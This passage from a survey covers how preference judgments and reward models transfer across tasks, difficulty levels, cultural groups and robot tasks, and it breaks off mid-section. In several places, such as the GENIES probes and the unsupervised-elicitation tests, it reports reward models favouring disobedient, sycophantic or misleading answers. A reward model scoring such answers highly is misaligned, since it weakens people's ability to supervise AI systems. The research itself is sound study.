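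Researchers could also train two reward models on equal numbers of general chat pairs, one on pairs where an error decides the choice and one on pairs where both answers are correct. If the second model did no better than the first on stories, that would be strong evidence against the error-detection explanation. It would also be strong evidence against it if new annotators matched the WritingPreferenceBench labels only slightly more often than the single-score models do, because there would then be little failure to explain.

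## From easy questions to hard ones

Far fewer people can judge a proof in topology than can tell whether a grocery list is healthy. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase, Bansal and colleagues cite evidence that even people who have or are studying for PhDs get up to 40% of some specialized physics problems wrong. Judgments of answers to such problems would be expensive and unreliable.

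Developers could instead collect judgments on easier questions and hope that the reward model learns a standard that also applies to harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. The labels are reliable but cover only easy cases, whereas the labels in the weak-teacher experiments of Le and colleagues contained mistakes.

### Sixty-nine changes of task

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of source and target datasets, which they compare to wind tunnels for aircraft parts. A reward model that generalizes from simple to university mathematics is more likely to generalize to questions that nobody can grade.

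Few of the labels record a person's choice. ChatGPT wrote 24 of the 68 datasets entirely, with GPT-4 filtering the results, and 11 already existed. The other 33 mix existing and generated text, usually by pairing a good response with a bad one from ChatGPT. The criterion is always whether a response follows the instruction. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 94% of the labels on average, but with only 61% in a dataset where the task was to pick the Reddit comment that got more votes.

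Most of the 69 shifts are "extreme", meaning they make a large change, such as to the subject, language or difficulty. Reward models often handled these well. When trained on Python problems, a reward model built on LLaMA-30B was 84% accurate on US history questions, though a caption elsewhere in the paper gives 90%. When trained on easy pattern-completion puzzles, it was 75% accurate on much harder ones.

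The remaining shifts are probes that separate following an instruction from traits that usually go with it, such as being helpful or sounding like ordinary internet text. The table shows LLaMA-30B's percentage scores on some of them after training on narrow source datasets.

| Source | Probe | Accuracy after source training | Accuracy after target training |
|---|---|---|---|
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12.4 | 100 |
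| Puzzles | Trick questions that invite a common human mistake | 13.2 | 100 |
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42.4 | 95.2 |
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 45.6 | 91.9 |
| Python | Questions about popular misconceptions | 58.8 | 93.9 |
| Puzzles | Responses that repeat a user's mistake | 94.4 | 96.8 |

The first two rows show reversed transfer. In the history data, the helpful answer was also the one that followed the instruction, so the model could not learn from the training pairs which mattered. The last column shows that it could have learned the right distinction from other examples.

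The best-known probe offers the responder a reward, such as $100, for disobeying. Clymer and colleagues write that reward models trained on general instructions preferred blatantly disobedient responses in this test, but their scores imply an accuracy of about 50%, which is closer to guessing. On requests for a wrong answer, the scores imply that the same model got only about 10% of pairs right.

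Many of the reward models' mistakes matched those of the original language model. Clymer and colleagues took LLaMA before reward training and recorded which response in each pair it assigned a higher probability. The trained reward models matched these picks on 70% of target pairs, but matched the correct labels on only 66%. Larger models, up to 30 billion parameters, did better on the extreme shifts but on average no better on the probes.

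Replacing 6 of the 650 training pairs with target pairs fixed the problem on most of the shifts where the researchers tried this. But when the preferred response was always shorter in the source and always longer in the target, the reward model kept failing even when target pairs made up 10% of its training data. It may have memorized those pairs and otherwise kept scoring shorter responses higher.

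### The 15 hardest shifts

For the GENIES benchmark, Clymer and colleagues chose 15 varied shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning generalized poorly. Results on the benchmark therefore say little about how often reuse fails in general. The researchers measure success by differential elicitation:

$$\mathrm{DE}=\frac{S-Z}{T},$$

where $S$ is accuracy on the target after source training, $Z$ is the accuracy of picking the likelier text, and $T$ is accuracy after training on target examples. A method that matched target training on all 15 shifts would score 48%.

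Mass mean shift (MMS) did best. It leaves the language model unchanged and averages the model's internal activity separately over preferred and rejected responses. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and for a new pair, MMS picks the response whose activity lies further in that direction. The table compares MMS with LoRA, the fine-tuning baseline, which trains a small set of added weights.

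| Method | 15 benchmark shifts | Extreme shifts | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMS | 12% | 7% | 14% |
| LoRA | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| Guessing | −1% | −24% | 8% |

The benchmark puts LoRA at a disadvantage because the researchers picked shifts on which it had failed. Across all the extreme shifts, LoRA and MMS tied. Almost two-thirds of MMS's lead on the benchmark comes from the length shift, where LoRA got nearly every pair wrong and MMS got about 60% right. On 6 of the 15 shifts, MMS did no better than guessing, or barely better.

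Two of the 15 go from easy questions to hard ones. Both methods did better than the untrained model on general instructions, but neither did on programming.

### Grading solutions to harder problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues argue that a reward model generalizes to hard problems better than a language model that has to solve them, because checking a solution is easier than finding one. They trained on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested on all five levels.

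Sun and colleagues used labels for individual solution steps instead of preferences. In one dataset, PRM800K, people had graded each step as correct or not. In another, Math-Shepherd, a program had estimated how likely each step was to lead to the right final answer. Researchers call a model trained on such labels a process reward model. Sun and colleagues also used answer keys for the easy problems.

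The reward models helped choose among solutions. The researchers sampled many solutions to each problem, added up the scores of those that reached the same final answer, and picked the answer with the highest total. This beat a simple majority vote, and the advantage was larger on the hard problems.

Reinforcement learning helped much less. The table shows the percentage of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved. The answer keys covered only easy problems, but the reward model also scored attempts at hard ones.

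| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on PRM800K solutions | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| Then PPO with answer keys | 42.0 | 14.1 |
| Then PPO with answer keys and reward model | 45.4 | 14.9 |
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath solutions | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| Then PPO with answer keys | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| Then PPO with answer keys and reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 |

The best model solved 34.0% of the test problems, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all five levels. Nearly all the improvement came on easy problems, although Sun and colleagues present the result as a success for easy-to-hard generalization. In both halves of the table, the version with the reward model solved only two more of the roughly 262 hard problems than the version without it.

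Programming gave better evidence. The researchers trained a 34-billion-parameter reward model on introductory problems and used it to pick the best of 16 programs. Its picks solved 32 of 300 interview-level problems, while the language model's most likely program solved 18. On 100 competition problems, the reward model's picks solved 3 and the most likely program solved 1.

Later tests measured how much accuracy process reward models lose on harder problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions from 12 language models and had experts mark the first wrong step, if there was one. They also trained a reward model on the human grades in PRM800K, which cover MATH problems. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that model's accuracy separately for flawed and correct solutions. The last column shows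 how often the first three experts agreed on a flawed solution. All figures are percentages.

| Problems | First error found | Correct solution accepted | Experts agreed on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 53.1 | 95.3 | 66.7 |
| Competition (MATH) | 48.0 | 90.1 | 59.4 |
| Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | 35.7 | 87.3 | 52.8 |
| Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | 29.8 | 86.1 | 47.8 |

The reward model still accepted most correct solutions to olympiad problems, but it found the first error in less than a third of the flawed solutions from Omni-MATH. Some of that drop reflects the difficulty of the task, since solutions to harder problems have more steps and experts agreed less about where those solutions went wrong. But the reward model's accuracy fell by 44% between the first row and the last, compared with 28% for expert agreement.

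Automatic step labels also treat a correct final answer as a sign of sound reasoning, which is reliable on easy problems but close to useless on the hardest ones. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found mistakes in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for Omni-MATH problems.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports a more favourable result. A small reward model trained only on MATH problems beat a Skywork model of the same size on both olympiad sets. The Skywork model is a weak baseline, however. It scored about 19 out of 100 on each set, using a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. On the same measure, the model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human grades scored 50.7 and 44.3.

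A reward model that reasons before it judges may lose less accuracy as problems get harder. Zheng and colleagues had o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, check the same solutions. Its combined score fell by only 10.8 points, from 93.2 on grade-school problems to 82.4 on Omni-MATH.

### Learning to answer from easy examples

Hase and colleagues studied language models that answer questions, not reward models, and their labels came from answer keys. They gave the models easy or hard examples, then tested them on hard questions about science, mathematics and general knowledge. Their main measure is the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy ones provide:

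$$\text{supervision gap recovered}=\frac{\text{easy}-\text{none}}{\text{hard}-\text{none}},$$

where each term is accuracy on hard questions after training on easy examples, hard examples or none.

Easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. They could be the better choice if hard examples cost twice as much, or if 20% of the hard examples were mislabeled compared with 10% of the easy ones. A large difference in difficulty reduced the benefit. On college science questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade ones recovered 57%.

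These percentages can make a small gain look large. If a model scores 50% without examples and 54% with hard ones, easy examples that raise it to 53% recover 75% of the gap. Hase and colleagues think the examples mostly draw out knowledge the model already has, which would explain why ten easy ones can be enough.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They took the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions and estimated an ability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $\beta$ for each question, with

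$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\theta-\beta).$$

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with a language model and a question as the two things being compared. The researchers sorted each set of questions into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels. When the training and test levels were far apart in either direction, fine-tuning sometimes made a model perform worse than before, which is called negative transfer.

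Kordi and colleagues say that this challenges the findings of both Hase and Sun, but the studies measured different things. Sun and colleagues' main claim was about reward models, which Kordi and colleagues did not train. Kordi and colleagues also ranked questions by how hard models find them, and most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had almost no correlation with that ranking. A set of questions that people find hard therefore includes many that models find easy, which may be why easy examples worked so well for Hase and colleagues.

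Both kinds of difficulty affect whether judgments can be reused. People can't judge reliably when questions are too hard for them, and a model may be unable to apply the standard it learned from their judgments to questions that are too hard for it.

### Choosing which easy questions to ask

A developer who has not yet collected the source judgments can choose questions whose answers will matter for the target. The usual method picks the question expected to reveal most about the judge's reward function. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out that this method wastes questions on details that make no difference in the target. For example, if all the target answers are equally polite, the developer does not need to learn how much a judge values politeness.

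Their method keeps a range of reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far. For each possible question $Q$, it considers the answers $q$ that the judge might give and asks how well the reward functions that remain plausible would agree on the target. It then picks the question with the highest expected agreement:

$$Q^*=\arg\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\mid q}\big[f(R_w,R_{w'})\big].$$

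Here $R_w$ and $R_{w'}$ are two reward functions that fit the answers, and $f$ measures their agreement on examples from the target. The method needs target examples but no target judgments. Once the remaining reward functions agree about the target, asking more questions has no value, even if the functions still disagree about the source.

The researchers tested this with comments from two Reddit forums, using one for veterinary questions as the source and one for philosophy as the target. They described each comment by 11 features, including its tone, several readability scores and its relevance to the original post. With the same number of questions, their method predicted preferences on the philosophy forum better than the usual method did.

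However, the preferences were simulated. Ellis and colleagues drew 50 random sets of feature weights and, for each set, had a program give the answer the weights implied about 95% of the time. Each simulated judge used the same weights on both forums, so the criterion could not change from one to the other. Real readers might want simple language from a vet and precise language from a philosopher, and no choice of veterinary questions would reveal that.

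### Hard cases without known answers

Researchers can measure easy-to-hard transfer only on hard cases with known answers, but developers want to reuse easy judgments where reliable answers are missing. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for questions such as unsolved scientific problems, which nobody can label reliably. Clymer and colleagues make a similar point about GENIES, where a model can do well on every task by imitating human judgment.

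The selection of test cases can also hide failures. Zheng and colleagues used experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics to label solutions, and gave them access to reference solutions. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because fewer than three of the five experts agreed. The discarded solutions may have been among the hardest, so accuracy on the full range of olympiad solutions could be lower than the table suggests. Separately, a language model's pretraining data may include published answers. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues could rule this out, and a model that reproduces a hard answer from its training data gets the same score as one that has generalized.

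Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried to make such tests more realistic. Their easy-to-hard method learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then judged whether harder statements were true. They compared it with methods that use no labels.

None of the methods was reliable on every test. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. On a test of whether political statements were factually correct, the answers from almost all the methods followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their factual accuracy. The methods were also about as confident on questions of political values, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics.

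The easy-to-hard method had one clear success. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it scored a random safe sequence of computer commands above a random malicious one 87% of the time. The methods that learned from unlabelled commands reached at most 75% when nearly all of those commands were safe, as they would be in practice. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the easy-to-hard method reached only 67%. Without labelled malicious commands, a developer could not have told the 87% result from the 67% one, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

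One way around the problem is to find a task that people judge badly but has known answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes such a task. Five annotators were only 60% accurate on it, while a language model given correct examples reached 80%. A method that used no human labels also reached 80%. Researchers could use a task like this to test reuse directly, by training on the cases people get right and testing on those they get wrong.

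That would still only test judgments that have a correct answer. The same paper includes a task in which the preferred poem is always the one that mentions the sun. The method without labels failed on this task because nothing about the idea of a good poem suggests that it should mention the sun. Training a model on a preference like that requires someone's judgments, and on the hard cases there are no known correct answers to use instead.

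## From one group of people to another

If the task, prompts and responses stay the same and only the judges change, reuse can still work even when people disagree a lot. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries prefer the same response. A reward model that learns the majority view in one country matches 60% of judgments in both. It serves many people badly, but it loses no accuracy in the second country. If only 40% of people in the second country prefer that response, accuracy falls from 60% to 40%. Many studies measure disagreement between people, but far fewer train a model on one group's judgments and test it on another's.

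### Ratings from 75 countries

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. The US and UK samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Most participants held six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about a subject that was controversial where they lived. Up to four language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer with a slider.

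The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them and on the subject of the conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, Llama-7B fell seven places in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four places in the US. Zephyr-7B did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.

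Kirk and colleagues also tested reuse by having a random group of participants choose one model by its average rating, then measuring how well that model suited other people. In the US, a model chosen by 100 men tended to suit the whole population less well than one chosen by 100 representative participants. A model chosen by 100 white participants tended to suit the whole population slightly better, but it suited non-white participants worse, and the overall average did not show this. US participants rated even the most popular model highest at most 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others, compared with 25% for a model picked at random.

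### When the candidates are too alike

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how often judges agree. PRISM has only one judge per prompt, so its rate of agreement is unknown. However, Verhoeven and colleagues suspected that reward models trained on Community Alignment had memorized features of one recruitment wave.

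In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues showed everyday chatbot requests to nationally representative samples from the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each request came with a language model's default answer and three other responses, which the researchers had selected to express opposite values or a balance between them. Some sets contrasted secular with traditional values, and others contrasted self-expression with an emphasis on economic and physical security.

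In every country, average preferences were close to the balanced response, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. A person's country therefore leaves much of their preference unexplained. Language models varied much less. In English, all 21 models tested leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a position that matched only 41% of people's scores.

This uniformity can hide differences between judges. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want secular advice. If every candidate reply is secular, both groups choose on other grounds, such as warmth or clarity. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a trait that two responses share cancels out of the difference between their scores, so no number of such pairs can show how much a judge values it.

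A calculation shows how much this can distort a test of reuse. Suppose two groups have the same preferences except on pairs of responses that express different values, where their preferences are opposite. Suppose also that a reward model trained on either group's judgments is 70% accurate for both groups on ordinary pairs. On pairs that differ in values, it is 90% accurate for its own group and 10% accurate for the other.

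| Share of pairs that differ in values | Accuracy on the same group | Accuracy on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 67% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |

The people are the same in both rows, but reuse looks nearly harmless in the first row and produces reversed transfer in the second. A small loss between groups is therefore reassuring only if the candidates differed in ways the groups could disagree about.

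As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues ask one model for four responses at once and instruct it to make them represent diverse values. The share of sets containing at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing one that emphasized security rose from 30% to 53%.

They then trained language models on PRISM prompts to favour one value at a time. Models trained on ordinary candidates, including PRISM's original responses from 21 models, beat their starting versions only about half the time. Models trained on the varied candidates won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so this experiment shows what a model can learn from the candidates, not what real people chose.

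### Training on some people and testing on others

In *PEBS* (2026), Raj trained a reward model on 1,113 PRISM participants, and it correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices made by 278 others. The split was random, so both groups came from the same population, and the result is a baseline for predicting strangers' choices rather than a test of transfer between cultures. Without an agreement ceiling, we can't tell how much of the remaining 36% reflects different tastes and how much reflects inconsistent ratings.

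In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues came closer to a test between populations. They fine-tuned two reward models, already trained on general preference data, on PRISM participants, separately for each of seven countries. The table gives accuracy in percent on other participants from the same country.

| Country | OpenAssistant, general | OpenAssistant, tuned | Tülu 3, general | Tülu 3, tuned |
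|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 61.5 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 62.9 |

Tuning on local judgments raised the average of OpenAssistant, the older and smaller model, by 3.6 points, but raised Tülu 3's by only 0.3. OpenAssistant may have improved because it learned to judge PRISM's unusual material, which consists of short answers, often on controversial subjects. If it had improved by learning national preferences, Tülu 3 should probably have gained more too. The researchers could have checked this by tuning a model on Chileans' judgments and testing it on Mexicans', but they report no such control.

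The figures for single countries are also imprecise. Oh and colleagues included countries with more than 20 participants and kept about 15% of participants for testing, so a country with 30 would have only four or five test users. All the conversations were in English, which excludes most people in Chile and Mexico.

Oh and colleagues then tried to isolate what was distinctive about each country by training only on pairs where the general model disagreed with the local judge. Average accuracy on all pairs fell to 46.9% for OpenAssistant and 39.1% for Tülu 3. The selection method can explain why accuracy fell below 50%. Every remaining pair contradicts the general model, so training teaches the opposite of that model's preferences. Reversing all of Tülu 3's original choices would give 37.4%, close to the observed 39.1%. The discarded forum pairs in the WorldPM experiments failed in a similar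 way. A pair may contradict a general reward model because of cultural differences, a careless rating or the model's own mistake.

The full method gives a pair less weight when the general model disagrees strongly with the judge. One version raised OpenAssistant's average to 63.4%, 1.3 points more than ordinary tuning. For Tülu 3, weighting without filtering reached 63.0%, almost the same as ordinary tuning.

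The differences are larger for humour. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes models that choose the funnier of two texts, each trained on one of three collections with different audiences. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on ScaleAI | Tested on H.Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83 | 52 | 51 |
| ScaleAI | 72 | 64 | 66 |
| H.Arena | 61 | 61 | 77 |

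The Reddit model did best on its own audience and little better than guessing on the others. The ScaleAI model did worse on its own audience than on either of the others, so transfer can be much better in one direction than in the other. The collections differ in their jokes as well as their audiences, so these losses can't be attributed to taste alone. For example, the Reddit model may have learned what gets votes on Reddit.

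### Shared reasons with different weights

People may disagree about particular responses and still want the same few things. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for shared preferences in 18,319 English comparisons from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o inferred why the voter had chosen one response in each pair, producing 4,469 differently worded preferences, and then grouped these into 230 categories. The 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons covered more than 89% of the original preferences.

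Clarity appeared in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29%, and conciseness and relevance in 15% each. In computer science questions, voters cared mostly about these general qualities and hardly ever about humour, while engagement, originality and humour mattered more in the arts and humanities.

As a check, 50 people each looked at 20 comparisons and selected plausible reasons for the original voter's choice. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" about 8% of the time. But they were explaining someone else's choice, so they could confirm only that the reasons were plausible.

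The paper says the 21 categories capture most of the variation between individuals, which is more than its evidence shows. The 89% is a share of the list of inferred preferences and doesn't measure how much people differ. Removing rare categories also removes preferences that only a small group holds. Two people can share every preference on the list and still disagree about a response, because one gives more weight to thoroughness and the other to conciseness. These weights matter for choosing a model. GPT-4 ranked first overall in the Arena data, but in comparisons where conciseness was a reason for the choice, GPT-3.5 ranked first and GPT-4 third.

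PRISM's survey supports the same conclusion. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities in a model from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and these ratings varied fairly little between participants. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Old judgments should therefore transfer best when one answer is clearer or more accurate than the other, and worst when both are competent but express different values.

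### Adapting to new people with few labels

If people share many preferences, a developer can keep what a reward model has learned and collect new judgments only where preferences differ. Simply adding a small group's judgments to a large pool won't capture those differences, because the pooled scores follow the Borda count, in which the larger group's judgments dominate.

The smallest adjustment uses two numbers per person. Some people rate everything generously, and some use only part of the scale. Raj predicted a person's rating as $\alpha r+\beta$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\alpha$ is how strongly that person's ratings respond to it, and $\beta$ is their general level. With few ratings per person, separate estimates are noisy, so he moved each one towards the average:

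$$\hat\alpha=\omega\,\alpha_{\text{person}}+(1-\omega)\,\alpha_{\text{average}},\qquad \omega=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ measures how much people truly differ, and $V$ measures the uncertainty in this person's estimate. Someone with many ratings has a small $V$, so their estimate stays close to the value from their own ratings. The method treats $\beta$ the same way.

On PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.3%, because multiplying all the scores by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change their order. Most of the gain came from $\beta$, which captures how generously each person rates. Demographic information would have been a poor substitute. Of six traits, including age, region and education, only gender was reliably related to these numbers, and it explained less than 2% of the variation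 in $\beta$.

Changing which response wins requires changing the reward model itself. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, did this in three stages. They started with a language model, trained it on fewer than 200,000 general preference pairs, and then fine-tuned it for one of four domains: academia, business, entertainment, or literature and art. In the last stage, the model can forget the general preferences. Using more varied general data in the second stage helped prevent this. So did training the model in the last stage to both rank responses and predict the text of the preferred ones, as Askell and colleagues had done with forum data.

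ChatGPT answered about 13,000 questions while playing a practitioner in each domain, and the researchers counted each domain's answer as preferred in that domain. No academics or business people supplied these preferences, so a reward model could succeed by recognizing how ChatGPT imitates an academic, whether or not academics would like the result.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) has a similar weakness. It uses the profiles of PRISM's 1,500 real participants, but GPT-4o role-played them and made about 110,000 choices for them. Success on this data means predicting the choices GPT-4o makes when role-playing someone with a given profile.

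### Adding a few parameters

Fine-tuning a reward model on new preferences can make it forget the original task. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a reward model for closing a drawer on 200 preferences for approaching from the right. The new model gave high rewards only to a narrow range of movements. A robot trained on it could learn to avoid the left side and push the table instead of closing the drawer.

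FLoRA freezes the original weights $W_0$ of each layer and adds a correction:

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

$A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, and only they change during training. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, while two matrices of the size used in the experiments have 8,192 together. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially gives the original rewards. The developer can remove the correction later. With so few adjustable weights, a small set of preferences is less likely to disturb the rest of the reward function.

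FLoRA often needed fewer than 100 preferences. On the drawer task, its combined reward for doing the job and following the new style was about 19% higher than the average for the alternatives. The researchers also tested it on two physical robots, including a four-legged one that learned to stay on one side of the person it was following. But a program supplied the preferences in every experiment. In simulation, the program applied a fixed reward function and made errors about 10% of the time. A real user's wishes are much more complicated because they change and are inconsistent.

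### Inferring preferences from examples

A model could also adapt without any new training, by reading a few of a person's past choices and predicting the next one. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied this with a simplified transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They assumed that each person scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. For each past pair, let $d_j$ be the difference in features and $z_j$ be 1 or −1 depending on the choice. The simplified transformer computes

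$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}z_j d_j$$

from $M$ choices and applies one fixed matrix to estimate the person's weights.

Sun and colleagues proved that this can fail for some people even with unlimited examples. The probability of a choice can't exceed 100%, so $\hat\mu$ barely changes as strong preferences get stronger, and one fixed matrix can't correct for that for everybody. They conclude that choices alone are fundamentally insufficient, but the proof covers only this simplified transformer. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression could recover the weights from enough varied choices.

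Their solution is to record how long each choice takes, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, the difference between the two responses' scores is

$$d^\top\theta=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]},$$

where $\theta$ holds the person's weights and $t$ is the response time. If the difference rises from 1 to 3, the expected time falls by about a third. Dividing by time makes the signal grow in proportion to the preference, so a fixed matrix can read it.

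The researchers also trained GPT-2, an older language model, on this task. In the table, "familiar" people resemble those in the training data, and "new" people do not. Accuracy is in percent.

| People | Choices only, familiar | Choices only, new | With response times, familiar | With response times, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 92.5 | 69.4 | 90.5 | 87.5 |
| Real, 16 examples each | 67.5 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 70.5 |

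The real data came from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one item from the chosen pair at random. The features already included each person's own ratings of the foods, so the model had to learn how people combine their tastes under risk, not which foods they liked. Response times may help less with text, because the time someone takes to compare two long answers also depends on how fast they read.

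### Stating the preference in the prompt

The most direct way to adapt is to have people say what they want. This works only if the reward model takes the statement into account, and even the best reward model often failed to do this on RMGAP, a benchmark by Zhou and Li. Each of its 1,097 tasks has four responses that differ in traits such as formality, length and technical detail, and each prompt suits a different response. In a task about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

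Choosing between two responses was easier than picking the right one of four, but the best reward model, a Skywork model, still preferred the suitable response in only 70% of pairs. Rephrasing a prompt also changed the rankings. Across the original wording and two paraphrases, the Skywork model ranked the four responses identically only 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, was almost as accurate when it ranked all four at once, but its rankings stayed the same only 16% of the time.

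RMGAP doesn't include data from real users either. Language models wrote the responses and the prompts, and they had access to all four responses when writing each prompt, so the prompts may signal the intended style more clearly than people's prompts usually do.

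## From one robot task to another

Researchers also use preference judgments to train robots. A person watches two short clips of a robot's behaviour and picks the better one. A clip consists of states, such as the positions of an arm and a door, and the actions the robot took in them. The reward model scores each step, and the difference between the two clips' total scores goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. The robot then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

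The previous section described adapting a robot's reward model to a new person's style, while this one covers changes to the task itself. A reward learned on one task may have to work with a different goal, different objects or different physics, and each action affects what the robot can do next.

### Learning from many earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used comparisons from earlier tasks to reduce the number that a new task needs. They worked mainly in Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a window or opening a drawer. A single set of scores can't fit all of these tasks, because they have different goals. The researchers therefore looked for a starting point from which a little training would produce a good reward model for any of them. If $\psi$ stands for the reward model's weights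 and $L_i$ for its loss on the comparisons from task $i$, their method minimizes

$$\sum_i L_i\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla L_i(\psi)\big).$$

The expression in the large brackets is the weights after one training step of size $\alpha$ on task $i$. The method is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly.

On a new task, the robot practises while a judge compares some of its clips. After each batch of comparisons, the reward model returns to its starting weights and retrains on all the comparisons so far. A version that continued from its latest weights did worse.

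The researchers used 10 earlier tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation, for a total of 1.5 million. A program made all of these comparisons using the tasks' known rewards. Six new tasks then needed between 200 and 2,500 comparisons each, 20 times fewer than an earlier method, PEBBLE, had used without training on earlier tasks. The robot solved almost all of the new tasks nearly every time, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the smaller number of comparisons.

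The method saved about 93,000 comparisons across all six tasks. If every comparison cost the same, a developer would need almost 100 new tasks to recover the cost of the first 1.5 million. The method makes more sense when people judge only the new task and the labels for the earlier tasks are free, for instance because engineers have already written rewards for them.

Hejna and Sadigh also tried this with real users. One person who knew the method well trained the arm to close a window with 64 comparisons and a door with 100. PEBBLE failed on the window but made some progress on the door, probably because the arm can close a door by slamming into it. The earlier tasks had led the new reward model to favour grasping the handle first, which the researchers cite as a case of earlier tasks restricting the reward too much.

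The usual way of choosing comparisons also worked badly with people. It picks pairs of clips on which several reward models disagree, but the two clips often looked identical to the user. The researchers let the user skip pairs and chose half of the pairs at random. On a simpler reaching task with four users, results got worse once fewer than 75% of a user's choices agreed with the true reward.

Finally, they trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real arm. When reaching for a point, the arm stopped an average of 5.6 to 6.1 cm away, compared with 10.5 to 12.9 cm for PEBBLE. Neither method met the researchers' own standard of 2.5 cm. A program supplied the comparisons and the learning took place in simulation, so the experiment did not test the reward model on real physics.

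### Matching clips between two tasks

In *PEARL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) tried to use no judgments on the new task. Their method starts with a few clips from the source task, a preference label for every pair of those clips, and some unlabelled clips from the new task. It then has three steps.

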